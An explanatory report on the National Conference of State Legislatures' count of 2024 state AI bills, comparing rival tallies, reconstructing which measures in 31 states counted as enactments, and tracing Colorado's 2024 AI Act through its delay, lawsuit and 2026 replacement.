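# The NCSL summary of state artificial intelligence legislation in 2024

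## The 2024 summary and what it counted as an AI bill

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) is a bipartisan organisation that serves lawmakers and legislative staff in the US states and territories. In 2024 its web page "Artificial Intelligence 2024 Legislation" listed and counted the AI measures before the state legislatures. At least 45 states, Puerto Rico, the Virgin Islands and Washington, D.C., introduced AI bills in the 2024 session, and 31 states, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands adopted resolutions or enacted legislation. NCSL tracked more than 400 measures. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law that year, so most AI lawmaking happened in the states, and the NCSL page was a convenient place to follow it. Law firms and academics drew on the page, and round-ups such as IPWatchdog's *Year in Review* (2024) repeated its totals of 45 and 31 states.

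NCSL also advocates for the states whose bills it counts. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Hooshidary, Canada and Clark, 2024), an NCSL report, describes the organisation as both a provider of research and an "effective and respected advocate for the interests of the states". An NCSL slide deck, *AI Legislation Trends Across the States* (2025), likewise lists "nonpartisan policy research" next to advocacy on Capitol Hill. This advocacy matters when people cite the counts in arguments over whether Congress should override state AI laws, because NCSL represents one side. The count itself has no obvious bias, and a commercial tracker, MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, also lists 45 states as introducing AI bills in 2024.

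### Bills, laws and resolutions

A bill is introduced when a member of a state's house or senate files it, and one member is enough. The bill then goes to a committee, where many bills die without a vote. If the committee approves it, the full chamber votes, the other chamber repeats the process (Nebraska has only one), and the two must agree on a single text. The governor can sign the bill or veto it, and in most states can also let it become law by doing nothing. A bill is enacted only when it becomes law, and the new duties may not start for another year or more. MultiState estimates that, on average, fewer than 15% of the bills state lawmakers introduce become law.

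A resolution is a formal decision of one or both chambers. Legislators adopt it by a vote, usually without the governor's involvement, and it rarely creates a duty for anyone outside government. One example from the 2024 session is Pennsylvania's House Resolution 170, which NCSL's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a briefing for New Mexico legislators, lists under studies. The headline uses two verbs because legislatures enact laws and adopt resolutions, and a state could be counted among the 31 states without passing a law.

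Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which leaves 46 states that met in 2024. The headline's "at least 45 states" therefore means every state in session, or all but one. *Mapping the Rise in State-Level AI Regulation in the US* (2024), by the law firm MBHB, took its figures from the NCSL page as of September 9 but reports that legislators in all 50 states proposed AI bills. That is almost certainly a mistake, though the firm's counts by subject fit well with NCSL's own and are useful below.

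### What went on the list

NCSL's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2024) describes AI broadly, as the use of computers for tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as learning and decision-making. Read literally, that includes face-matching software, self-driving cars and much else. State law did not draw a clearer boundary. In August 2024, NCSL presented an Oregon legislative task force with four definitions, taken from a federal act of 2020, a Connecticut law, a Texas law and the European Union's AI Act. In *The evolving AI regulation space*, DePaula, Gao and colleagues (2025) examined the 2024 enactments on NCSL's list and found that states define AI differently and sometimes do not define it.

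In practice, NCSL narrowed the list by listing some related subjects separately. The clearest case is deepfakes, meaning fabricated or altered audio, images or video that pass for a real person. NCSL's *State Legislative Update* (2024), slides for its own task force that May, has separate maps for AI and deepfake legislation and lists a separate web page for each. *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (2024), an open letter published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also counts the two separately, with AI enactments or resolutions in 31 states and deepfake enactments in at least 27.

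However, NCSL did not keep deepfake bills entirely separate from AI bills. A table of 2024 enactments on the Kentucky Legislature's website, sorted by the same kind of subject labels that NCSL used, includes Colorado's H 1147, a law almost entirely about deepfakes of election candidates. MBHB found Wisconsin's A 664, which requires political advertisers to disclose "synthetic media", on the NCSL page. DePaula and colleagues also found several acts on AI-generated election advertising and child pornography. The total of 400-odd measures therefore includes some deepfake bills, but probably not all.

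The evidence is thinner for facial recognition and self-driving cars. Neither subject has its own label in NCSL's charts for 2023 or 2025, which is consistent with NCSL having tracked them elsewhere. This isn't conclusive, because a bill on police use of facial recognition could easily go under "Government Use".

A tracker that excludes deepfake bills omits a large group that became law unusually often. Consumer Reports' *State AI Legislation Tracker* (2024) counted 111 deepfake bills in 43 states by September 2024, more than in any other category, and governors had signed 34 of them. It counted 20 bills on automated decision-making, the subject of Colorado's much-discussed AI Act, and two of those became law.

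### Focus areas

NCSL gave each bill on the list one or more subject labels, or focus areas; Florida's S 1680, for instance, has several. A bar chart in NCSL's slides from 2024 shows the number of bills under each of 23 labels, ranging from 2 to 153. These counts add up to 941, but the list held between 400 and 500 measures, so the average bill had about two labels. Because the chart counts a bill once under each of its labels, 941 is not the number of bills, and a label's share of that total is not its share of the legislation.

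Four of the six largest bars can be identified by size, because other documents give counts by subject. Hooshidary and colleagues count over 150 bills on government use of AI, which matches the top bar of 153. MBHB counts nearly 150 bills on private sector use (the closest bar is 137), more than 70 on studies (75) and 52 on elections (53). The elections match is the least certain, because there is also a bar of 56. NCSL published the labels with the numbers for 2023 in its Oregon briefing, *Artificial Intelligence Definitions* (2024), and for 2025 in the September 2025 slide deck.

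| Focus area | 2023 | 2024 (labels matched by size) | 2025 (to September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government use | 50 | 153 | 251 |
| Private sector use | 38 | 137 | 475 |
| Studies | 24 | 75 | 142 |
| Elections | 9 | 53 | 56 |

Government use covers rules for the state's own agencies. MBHB's examples include Maryland's S 818, which requires agencies to assess the impact of their high-risk AI systems. Private sector use covers rules for companies, such as California's AB 2013 on disclosing what data went into training a model. "Studies" covers mostly task forces and commissions, such as the one Indiana set up with S 150. In both 2023 and 2024, the largest group of bills concerned governments' own use of AI. Private sector use overtook it only in 2025, by a wide margin, so treating the 2024 total as a measure of pressure on AI companies wrongly applies the 2025 pattern to the year before.

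The chart was also at least three months old when NCSL presented it in December 2024, since its 23 totals are identical to those in the September 17 slides. The totals in the August version add up to 934, seven fewer than in September. But the number of labels with more than 50 bills each fell from seven to six between the two versions, so at least one label must have lost bills. NCSL was evidently relabelling or removing entries as well as adding them.

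### Other counts of the same year

Several other organisations counted state AI bills in 2024, and their totals differ by hundreds. MultiState, which tracks legislation for paying clients, published a running count in its September article *Summer School* and later a figure for the full year. Bloomberg Law's *AI Measures Expected at Forefront for State Legislatures in 2025* (2024) gives one total from BSA, a trade group for business software companies, and BSA (2024) gives another. VCU RISE, an institute at Virginia Commonwealth University, counted bills back to 2019. Two centres at New York University counted only laws, and LexisNexis' *States Enact Slew of Tech Legislation in 2024* (2024) reported their result.

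| Count | Bills introduced in 2024 | States | Enacted | Date of the count or report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSL | more than 400 | at least 45 | 79 (DePaula and colleagues' tally) | list retrieved March 2025 |
| MultiState, running | 694 | 45 | 80 | September 2024 |
| MultiState, full year | 635 | 45 | 99 | after the session |
| BSA, in Bloomberg Law | at least 407 | 41 | not given | October 15, 2024 |
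| BSA, own site | almost 700 | not given | not given | October 22, 2024 |
| VCU RISE | 470 | not given | not given | not given |
| New York University | not counted | not counted | 107, in 41 states | December 2024 |

Most of the gap between NCSL and MultiState comes from how they define an AI bill. MultiState says its list combines what many different clients regard as AI, and it includes self-driving cars, facial recognition, budget items for AI investment and "right to compute" bills, which protect the use of computing resources from regulation. MultiState's total fell from 694 to 635 while its count of enacted bills rose from 80 to 99. The number of bills introduced cannot fall, so MultiState must have removed some from the list or narrowed its definition. On the final figures, about 16% of its AI bills became law, close to its average for bills on any subject.

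The two BSA totals are only a week apart in October, when most legislatures had long since adjourned, so new filings do not explain the difference of nearly 300 bills. More likely, the 407 was a count from earlier in the year that was still circulating, although BSA may also have changed what it counted. The VCU RISE figures of 470 for 2024 and 132 for 2023 are very close to those MBHB took from the NCSL pages in September 2024 (almost 500 for 2024 and around 130 for 2023). The institute may well have used the same lists, in which case its total is not an independent check on NCSL's.

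Counts of states with AI laws also differ. New York University counted 41, while NCSL counted 31, even though NCSL also included states that had only adopted resolutions. Deepfake laws could explain much of the gap. At least 27 states passed them, and a state whose only AI law in 2024 concerned deepfakes might well be in the university's count but not in NCSL's.

A still higher number, 131, comes from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) write in *Regulating AI* that a single state had enacted an AI law in 2016 and that the number of such laws had grown to over 131 "by 2024". This could mean a running total or a total for one year, and until that is clear, 131 cannot be reliably compared with 79, 99 and 107.

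### The series from 2023 to 2026

NCSL's own series is the safest guide to the trend because one organisation decided what to count throughout, but its totals also change. NCSL's *State Legislation Update* (2024) reports at least 115 bills and resolutions introduced in the 2023 session and 27 enacted or adopted, as of January 10, 2024. The enactments and resolutions came from 18 states and Puerto Rico (NCSL, 2024). Eight months later, although the 2023 sessions were long over, MBHB read the total for that year as around 130 bills.

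The 2024 figures rose in the same way. News From The States reported that Heather Morton, who directs NCSL's work on technology policy, put the total at more than 300 bills for January to June. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers explore AI benefits, risks at national summit* (2024) reported that in August NCSL had AI bills in at least 40 states. The count of 45 states came later. Two articles that cite NCSL for 2024 can therefore give different figures and both be right, provided each gives the date its author checked.

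In 2025, legislators in all 50 states introduced about 1,000 AI bills, and 38 states enacted or adopted around 100 measures. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) used 1,033 bills from NCSL's tracker that October. The number of bills under the private sector label rose from 475 in September 2025 to 589 by the time of IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*. Late filing may explain part of that rise, and NCSL's habit of revising old lists probably explains some of it too.

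NCSL's tracker showed over 800 AI bills in 44 states and Washington, D.C., by March 20, 2026, according to *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), a post from the Free State Foundation, a think tank sceptical of regulation. Later figures come from counts other than NCSL's. Babwah Brennen's *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026) reported more than 100 new AI laws in more than half of the states by July 1. In December, Jones's *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (2026), a press release from a technology trade association, reported AI legislation in nearly every state with a 2026 session but gave no total.

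The number of states rose from 45 in 2024 to 50 in 2025 and fell to 44 in 2026, mostly because four states do not meet in even-numbered years. This makes 2024 the better comparison for 2026. Legislators had about 800 bills before them by March 20, 2026, compared with 400 to 500 in all of 2024. Some of the 800 may be old bills, because 23 of the 44 states that were in the second year of a two-year session in 2026 let unfinished bills carry over from the first, and the record year of 2025 left many unfinished.

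## What counted as an enactment in the 31 states

NCSL's headline does not name the 31 states, but the figure can be reconstructed from a spreadsheet on the Kentucky Legislature's website. On October 10, 2024, Kentucky's Legislative Oversight and Investigations Committee discussed its staff's report on the state government's use of AI, and a senator asked which 31 states had passed AI policy that year. *Legislative Oversight And Investigations Committee Meeting Request* (2024), the staff's written answer, gives a total of 68 pieces of legislation, out of 479 proposed. The accompanying spreadsheet has 68 entries from exactly 31 states, with the number, title, summary and focus areas of each measure.

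### Where the list came from

Neither document names NCSL as its source, so the link is an inference, but the evidence for it is strong. *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States*, a VCU RISE report by Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn, uses NCSL's yearly lists and sorts the approved bills by the party that controlled the legislature. For 2024, it attributes 52.9% to Democratic legislatures, 42.7% to Republican ones and 4.4% to the rest. On a list of 68, those shares equal 36, 29 and 3 measures, which matches the Kentucky list exactly. The report also counts the categories of three unusually broad bills, with eight for Washington's S 5838, seven for Florida's S 1680 and six for Maryland's S 818. The Kentucky list gives each of these bills the same number of labels.

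MBHB's September 2024 figures from the NCSL page include 19 enactments in 13 states on government use of AI. The Kentucky list has 21 entries with that label, in 15 states. Two of them are resolutions, from Louisiana and Pennsylvania, and without them the list has 19 entries in 13 states.

The Kentucky list is therefore almost certainly an early copy of NCSL's, without the territories. DePaula and colleagues found 79 enactments on the NCSL page in March 2025, including 13 from California. The Kentucky list has only two from California, but both versions have 66 from other states. The later additions all seem to have come from California, which was already on the list, so the number of measures could rise while the number of states stayed at 31.

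### Five kinds of enactment

The table sorts the 68 entries by what the AI-related part of each measure does. An act that does several things appears in the row for its strictest provision. Many states have entries in more than one row.

| Kind of enactment | Entries | States | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets, grants and tax credits | 21 | 16 | Wyoming H 1, Michigan H 5507 |
| Studies, advisory bodies and appeals | 17 | 16 | Pennsylvania HR 170, Louisiana HCR 66 |
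| Election and sexual-image laws | 13 | 11 | Wisconsin A 664, South Dakota S 79 |
| Rules and programmes for government | 11 | 6 | Maryland S 818, New Hampshire H 1688 |
| Rules for business | 6 | 4 | Illinois H 2472, South Carolina H 4754 |

The largest group of enactments only spends money or gives up tax revenue. Wyoming's state budget, H 1, includes funds for the University of Wyoming to build AI expertise. Michigan's school budget, H 5507, pays for work to raise awareness of responsible AI use in schools. Seven states (California, Connecticut, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska, New York and Wyoming) are on the list only because of measures like these. The list also includes some double counting. Maryland's H 582 and S 473 set up the same grant programme for start-ups, and both of California's entries belong to its 2024 budget.

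Most of the second group sets up a body to study AI or give advice. Pennsylvania's HR 170 orders a study of AI and its impact by an advisory committee, and Louisiana's HCR 66 provides for a joint legislative committee to study AI regulation. Each is its state's only entry, so removing the list's five resolutions would leave 29 states. Another of the five, New Jersey's AR 141, urges AI and content-sharing platforms to make voluntary commitments against harmful content but doesn't require them to do anything.

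The rules for government impose legal duties on public bodies. Maryland's S 818, the most thorough, requires every unit of state government to conduct certain inventories and assessments, directs the state's technology department to set policies and carry out monitoring, and bars agencies from using AI systems in some circumstances. New Hampshire's H 1688 prohibits state agencies from using AI to manipulate, discriminate against or surveil the public. Utah's H 366 bars courts from basing probation decisions solely on an algorithm or a risk score.

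Election and sexual-image laws apply to private individuals as well as companies. They include Wisconsin's A 664 on political advertising; South Dakota's S 79, which extends the crime of possessing child pornography to computer-generated material; and Alabama's H 172, which makes it a crime to distribute materially deceptive media to influence an upcoming election.

The focus areas do not reliably show these differences. "Private Sector Use" appears on 12 entries, but only three of them regulate business: Illinois's H 3773 on employers, South Carolina's H 4754 on real estate and Utah's S 149 on disclosure. The other nine include Maryland's grants for start-ups and Pennsylvania's study. Colorado's S 205, the best-known state law on business use of AI, does not have the label.

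The Kentucky staff's breakdown by subject is misleading for a different reason. It lists five bills on government use, although 21 carry that label. For this and most other subjects, the staff seem to have counted only the bills with a single label. Their seven subjects cover 31 of the 68 bills, which matches the number of states only by coincidence.

### From 31 states to 13, and from 13 to 4

People often read the 31 as the number of states that regulate AI, but counting those states would take a stricter rule. A reasonable one is to include an entry only if its AI-related part requires or forbids someone outside government to do something, enforceable by a penalty, a lawsuit or professional discipline. Grants don't qualify, even with conditions, because nobody has to apply.

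Under this rule, 13 states remain: Alabama, Colorado, Florida, Illinois, Indiana, New Hampshire, New Mexico, North Carolina, Oregon, South Carolina, South Dakota, Utah and Wisconsin. The other 18 paid for AI, studied it or directed their own agencies. Nine of the 13 qualify only because of laws on elections or sexual images. The other four are Colorado, Illinois, South Carolina and Utah.

The summaries are short, and more than a dozen do not mention AI, so the doubtful entries need checking against other records. Florida's S 1680 sets up an advisory council and creates crimes concerning generated child pornography, according to both the final text, Florida Legislature's *CS for CS for SB 1680* (2024), and a staff summary, the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 1680*. NCSL gives the bill seven labels, including "Private Sector Use" and "Provenance", which suggest wider duties for companies. A related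 House bill did contain such duties. FastDemocracy's *HB 1459* (2024) reports that it would have required certain companies to adopt safety and transparency standards, and that the House set it aside on March 5. NCSL's labels may come from an earlier version of the Senate bill. Florida therefore remains one of the 13 but is not counted among the four.

By contrast, the summary of Illinois's H 2472 on the Kentucky list covers the review of insurance claims and does not mention AI. But according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, when a health plan uses an automated process to judge whether treatment is medically necessary, only a clinical peer (a qualified health professional) may decide against the patient. The enacted version, Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0656*, amends the state's insurance code, so the duty applies to insurers. A second Illinois act, H 5395, also changes the rules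 on "algorithmic automated review processes" (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2024). Judging by the summaries alone, four entries regulate business, and these two raise the number to six. The number of states stays at four because Illinois was already counted for its law on employers.

Indiana could have been a fifth state because S 150, which creates an AI task force, also bars software suppliers from restricting the hardware on which a state agency runs their products. That rule regulates businesses, but it applies to software generally rather than to AI in particular. By the same reasoning, Massachusetts's H 4885, a firearms law, counts as a study because its AI provision only requires a commission to investigate.

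Both state totals are minimums, because a one-paragraph summary can't cover everything in a large act. New York's A 8808 is a budget act with many lettered parts, and the summary describes the AI provisions of only one, Part TT. If another part of the act imposes a duty on private parties, New York would be added to the 13 states.

Other evidence fits the small number of business rules. The six rules make up about 9% of the 68, and DePaula and colleagues, who coded the later list of 79, found that about 11% regulated business and industry. Consumer Reports names Colorado's S 205 and Illinois's H 3773 as the two laws on automated decisions that passed in 2024. The share may have been higher in 2025. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026), using MultiState's figures, reports that 26 of the 136 AI bills enacted that year, or about 19%, directly regulated AI, though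 MultiState's list differs from NCSL's.

### Hard cases

South Carolina is the weakest case of the four. H 4754 is mostly about the licensing and conduct of real estate agents, but one provision makes agents responsible for any work they produce with AI and treats a violation committed with AI as the agent's own. The provision passes the test because it binds private persons and refers to AI by name. But agents were presumably answerable for their own work already, and the provision does not require them to test or disclose anything. A reader who wants only laws that change how businesses use AI could fairly leave it out and count three states.

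Utah's H 249 bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for certain categories of nonhumans. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn read it as a ban on personhood for AI. It could matter a great deal one day, for instance if someone wanted an AI system to own property, but it currently imposes no duties on companies. The table lists it with the rules for government because it binds government bodies.

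Another Utah act, H 534, changes several state boards and abolishes the Deep Technology Talent Advisory Council. Abolishing the council is the only effect in its summary that looks relevant to AI, but the act counts as one of the 68, just as Colorado's S 205 does. Neither Utah case affects the number of states, because S 149 and an election law already put Utah in both groups.

### Laws missing from the list

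The most important gap in the Kentucky list is California, which has only its two budget entries there. On September 17, 2024, NCSL's slides still listed SB 1047, the state's bill on the largest AI models, as awaiting the governor's decision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed many other AI bills, as BSA reported in October, but none of those new laws is on the list. At least one of the new laws, AB 2013 on training data, regulates companies, so adding it moves California into both of the stricter counts.

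Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, which the governor signed in March 2024, is also missing from the Kentucky list. It protects a person's voice against unauthorised imitation, including by AI, and allows lawsuits against suppliers of tools made mainly for that purpose. The list's two Tennessee entries concern an advisory council and AI policies in schools and universities. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn also found only two approved AI bills in Tennessee from 2019 to 2024, so the act was apparently missing from NCSL's data as well. NCSL may have put it with deepfakes, which had a separate page.

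Kentucky is not among the 31 states, but MultiState's *Kentucky AI Policy Overview* reports that the state enacted laws on sexual and political deepfakes in 2024 and 2025. The next table adds the missing laws one at a time.

| Version of the list | States with any enactment | States that bind private persons or firms | The same, without election and sexual-image laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky's copy | 31 | 13 | 4 |
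| with California's later laws | 31 | 14 | 5 |
| with the ELVIS Act | 31 | 15 | 6 |
| with Kentucky's 2024 deepfake law | 32 | 16 | 6 |

The middle column's count would be much higher if it included every deepfake law, since at least 27 states passed one in 2024 and nearly all such laws restrict private conduct. The 13 mostly reflects which deepfake laws NCSL happened to list on its AI page, so it is not a reliable count of states with binding AI rules. The last column is more reliable. Its main uncertainty is whether to class the ELVIS Act as another deepfake law, which would make the final figure five.

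### The case for counting broadly

NCSL had good reasons to include studies and budgets. It serves legislators, who want to know what other states are trying, and its headline openly combines resolutions with laws. NCSL separated the approaches in its September slides, with groups for studying AI, government use and "targeted legislation". In an open letter published by IAPP, state lawmakers also included advisory councils and task forces in several states among their examples of 2024 enactments.

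Studies can also lead to law. Kentucky had an AI task force in 2024, and the Kentucky Senate Republicans credit its work with the passage of Senate Bill 4 in 2025. The law, the state's first set of guidelines for AI in state agencies, requires disclosures and creates a governance committee. MBHB expected task forces like Indiana's to have similar influence. A count limited to binding rules would miss this early stage, when outsiders probably have the best chance to affect what a state does.

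Study doesn't always come before regulation, however. Colorado created its AI task force with H 1468 in the same session in which it passed its AI regulation, S 205. Kentucky's task force is not on the list of enactments, even though its study clearly led to a law.

The number of bills introduced is probably a better measure of attention than the number enacted. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn treat it that way, and their figures show how far the two can differ. From 2019 to 2024, New York legislators proposed 128 AI bills and approved three, while Utah legislators proposed nine and approved eight.

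## Colorado's AI Act and the other 2024 laws on business use of AI

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 (S 205) was the first broad state law on how businesses use AI to make decisions about people. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024. Colorado never enforced it, and in May 2026 the state enacted a narrower replacement that applies from January 1, 2027. The 2024 act still counts as one of that year's enactments because the count includes every bill that became law in the session, even if it was later replaced.

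### What the 2024 act required

Suppose a Colorado employer with 200 staff buys software that scores and ranks job applicants. Recruiters interview the top 20 and reject everyone else. The final text, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), defines an AI system as "high-risk" if it makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision significantly affects whether, or on what terms, a person gets education, a job, a financial service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A substantial factor is AI output that assists in the decision and could change its outcome. The ranking helps recruiters choose whom to reject and could change who is rejected, so the software is high-risk even though recruiters make the final decision.

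The act excludes systems intended for narrow procedural tasks. It also lists ordinary tools, such as spreadsheets and calculators, that don't count as high-risk unless they become a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The definition of high-risk already leaves out tools that aren't a substantial factor, so the list exempts almost no additional tools.

The act mainly requires the software's developer and the employer, as its deployer, to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This means unlawful differential treatment or impact on grounds such as age, race, sex or disability. The word "impact" matters because software can disadvantage older applicants without processing their ages, for instance by marking down long careers.

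The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), as enacted, requires companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A company that did so would comply even if its system discriminated in a way that nobody could have foreseen. This duty is weaker than the duty to "avoid algorithmic discrimination" that one-line summaries often describe. That wording appeared in the summary of the bill as introduced and remains in the section headings of the final text. The act requires deployers to complete impact assessments only for high-risk systems, although HR Dive, a trade publication for personnel managers, reported that the requirement covers "all AI systems".

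The developer must give the employer documentation covering the software's intended uses, the type of data used to train it, its known limitations, how the developer tested it for discrimination, and how people should monitor it. The developer must also publish a summary of its high-risk systems. If the developer learns that the software has caused or probably caused discrimination, it must tell the attorney general and every deployer it knows of within 90 days.

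The employer needs a risk-management programme that sets out who looks for discrimination and how. The programme must be reasonable given the employer's size and a recognised standard, such as the AI risk framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The employer must also complete an impact assessment that describes the software's purpose, data and performance, analyses the risk of discrimination and records what the employer has done about that risk. It must repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification to the software. If the employer discovers that the ranking has caused discrimination, it too must notify the attorney general within 90 days.

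An employer must tell applicants about the software before making a decision. If the employer rejects an applicant, it must give the main reasons, including how much the software contributed, what type of data the software processed and where the data came from. The applicant can correct errors in the data, such as wrong employment dates, and can appeal the decision. A person must review the appeal if that is technically feasible.

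Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees could avoid having to run a risk programme, complete an impact assessment and publish a statement about their systems. This exemption applied only if they did not train the system on their own data, used it as the developer intended and made the developer's impact assessment available to consumers, among other conditions. They still had to take reasonable care with applicants and give them notice, an explanation and an appeal.

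Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and a rejected applicant could not sue under it. Violations counted as deceptive trade practices, with a maximum penalty of $20,000 each. A company that followed the act's procedures was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut this. A company also had a defence if it found and fixed a violation itself, for example through testing, and otherwise followed a recognised risk framework.

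### From signing to repeal

In a letter published when he signed the act, Polis wrote that he worried about its effect on the state's technology industry and expected legislators to revise it before its start date of February 1, 2026. Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, later committed to changes, including lighter disclosure duties for smaller companies.

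In April 2025, shortly before the session ended, Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone introduced Senate Bill 318, which would have delayed the act, narrowed it and exempted more companies. The bill failed when consumer groups and industry could not reach a compromise. Several Democrats then tried to delay the act through another bill, but Titone stopped them with a filibuster.

Polis called a special session that August. Senate Bill 4 would originally have let people who had received an adverse decision request a list of up to 20 personal characteristics that most influenced it, and would have made developers and deployers jointly liable. Consumer and labour groups supported the bill. Business groups thought the liability too heavy and mostly preferred House Bill 1008, which would have reduced companies' duties. Negotiations failed again, and legislators cut Senate Bill 4 down to a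 delay of the AI Act's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the act, which a presidential executive order had criticised by name in December 2025. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists xAI's constitutional claims that the act violates free speech, burdens interstate commerce, is too vague and denies equal protection. The US Justice Department asked to join the lawsuit on xAI's side on April 24.

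On the same day, Weiser and the plaintiffs jointly asked the court to suspend enforcement. According to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, their motion stated that he did not intend to enforce the act, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on April 27 in *Minute Order* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the order protects companies from penalties for alleged violations until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's injunction motion, which xAI had not yet filed. Because the parties agreed to the pause, it is not evidence that the act was unconstitutional.

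Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, after the legislature had twice failed to amend the act. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Polis signed it on May 14.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027, except for a few provisions that mostly concern rulemaking. The repeal of the 2024 act appears to take effect on the same date. If so, the 2024 act formally came into force on June 30, 2026, and remains law until the end of the year, though the court order prevents its enforcement. The common claim that the act never took effect may therefore be wrong, although *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) fairly calls it "never implemented".

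### The same employer under the 2026 law

The new law regulates "automated decision-making technology", which it defines as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output that helps someone make a decision about an individual. Most duties apply only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. The law gives ranking as an example of such influence, so it still covers the employer's software.

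| Question | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a duty of reasonable care against discrimination? | Yes, for developer and employer | No |
| Must the employer run a risk programme and assess impacts? | Yes | No |
| Must the developer supply documentation? | Yes, including tests for discrimination | Yes, but shorter |
| How do applicants learn about the software? | Directly, if possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
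| What does a rejected applicant receive? | Main reasons, the software's role and the data used | A description of the decision and the software's role within 30 days; data details on request |
| Can the applicant correct wrong data? | Yes | Yes, but not scores or predictions |
| When must a person review the decision? | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, as far as commercially reasonable |
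| Must the employer report discrimination it discovers? | Yes, within 90 days | No |
| Do small employers get an exemption? | Yes, from some duties | No |

The employer can now meet the first notice duty with a link beside the application form. After a rejection, it must explain the software's role and the applicant's rights. If the applicant asks for a review, the reviewer must be trained for the task, have the authority to overturn the decision, look at the relevant evidence and not simply default to the software's score. The employer must also keep records for three years.

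The biggest loss under the replacement law is prevention. The 2024 act required the employer to check whether its ranking disadvantaged older applicants, and the attorney general could sue it for failing to use reasonable care. The replacement doesn't require the employer or the developer to check. An applicant who suspects discrimination can sue under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, as before, and the court will divide fault between the two companies. The new law is stronger in one respect, because it generally voids contract terms that let a developer or deployer shift liability for its own discriminatory conduct to the other.

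The attorney general is still the only one who can enforce the law, and violations still count as deceptive trade practices. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if he thinks a fix is possible. He can skip that step if the company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly.

The replacement is narrower overall, as Zweifel-Keegan and most others describe it, but broader in some ways. It covers the smallest employers, and its definition includes scoring formulas that few people would call AI. However, it drops legal services and largely exempts health-care providers except in their hiring. It also no longer requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, although a separate 2026 law on chatbots has a similar requirement.

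### Objections to the 2024 act

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that companies cannot always identify what makes an AI system discriminate or who is responsible, and wanted legislators to strengthen civil rights law instead. Discrimination is hard to trace in complex software, but the act required reasonable care and a record of what the company had checked, not proof of a cause. The Colorado Technology Association's complaint that the act was vague is harder to answer, because the meaning of "reasonable care" depended heavily on rules that the attorney general never issued.

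Business groups also feared that compliance costs would fall hardest on start-ups. The exemption for small deployers only partly addressed this concern because it did not cover small developers. IBM and Microsoft, however, generally supported the act while asking for narrower provisions.

In December 2024, BSA proposed edits that would have limited "high-risk" to systems specifically designed, or substantially modified, to make consequential decisions. This would have excluded general-purpose products that customers used for hiring without the developer's involvement. But the edits would also have removed the "substantial factor" test, so the developer of the ranking software could have argued that its product only advises recruiters. Much of the software used in hiring could probably have avoided the "high-risk" label this way.

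Consumer and labour groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, Consumer Reports and the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, mostly defended the act as a basic level of protection. Several accused industry of misrepresenting what the act required. The groups also thought it was too weak in places and wanted independent audits, fewer exemptions and stronger enforcement. The case for disclosure is strong in hiring, because applicants can't challenge a ranking that they don't know exists. The case for impact assessments is less clear, because employers would have written their own and only the attorney general, not the public, could have demanded to see them.

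### The rules and the lawsuit in December 2026

The dispute has since moved to the rules for the replacement, some of which the attorney general must adopt by January 1, 2027. Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* dates the first formal draft to August 11, and a revised draft followed on October 6. The public hearing took place on October 26, as scheduled in Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). No final rules appear to have come out by early December, so businesses will have a few weeks at most to adapt to them.

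The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The request has some merit, because such a statement would not bind him or his successor.

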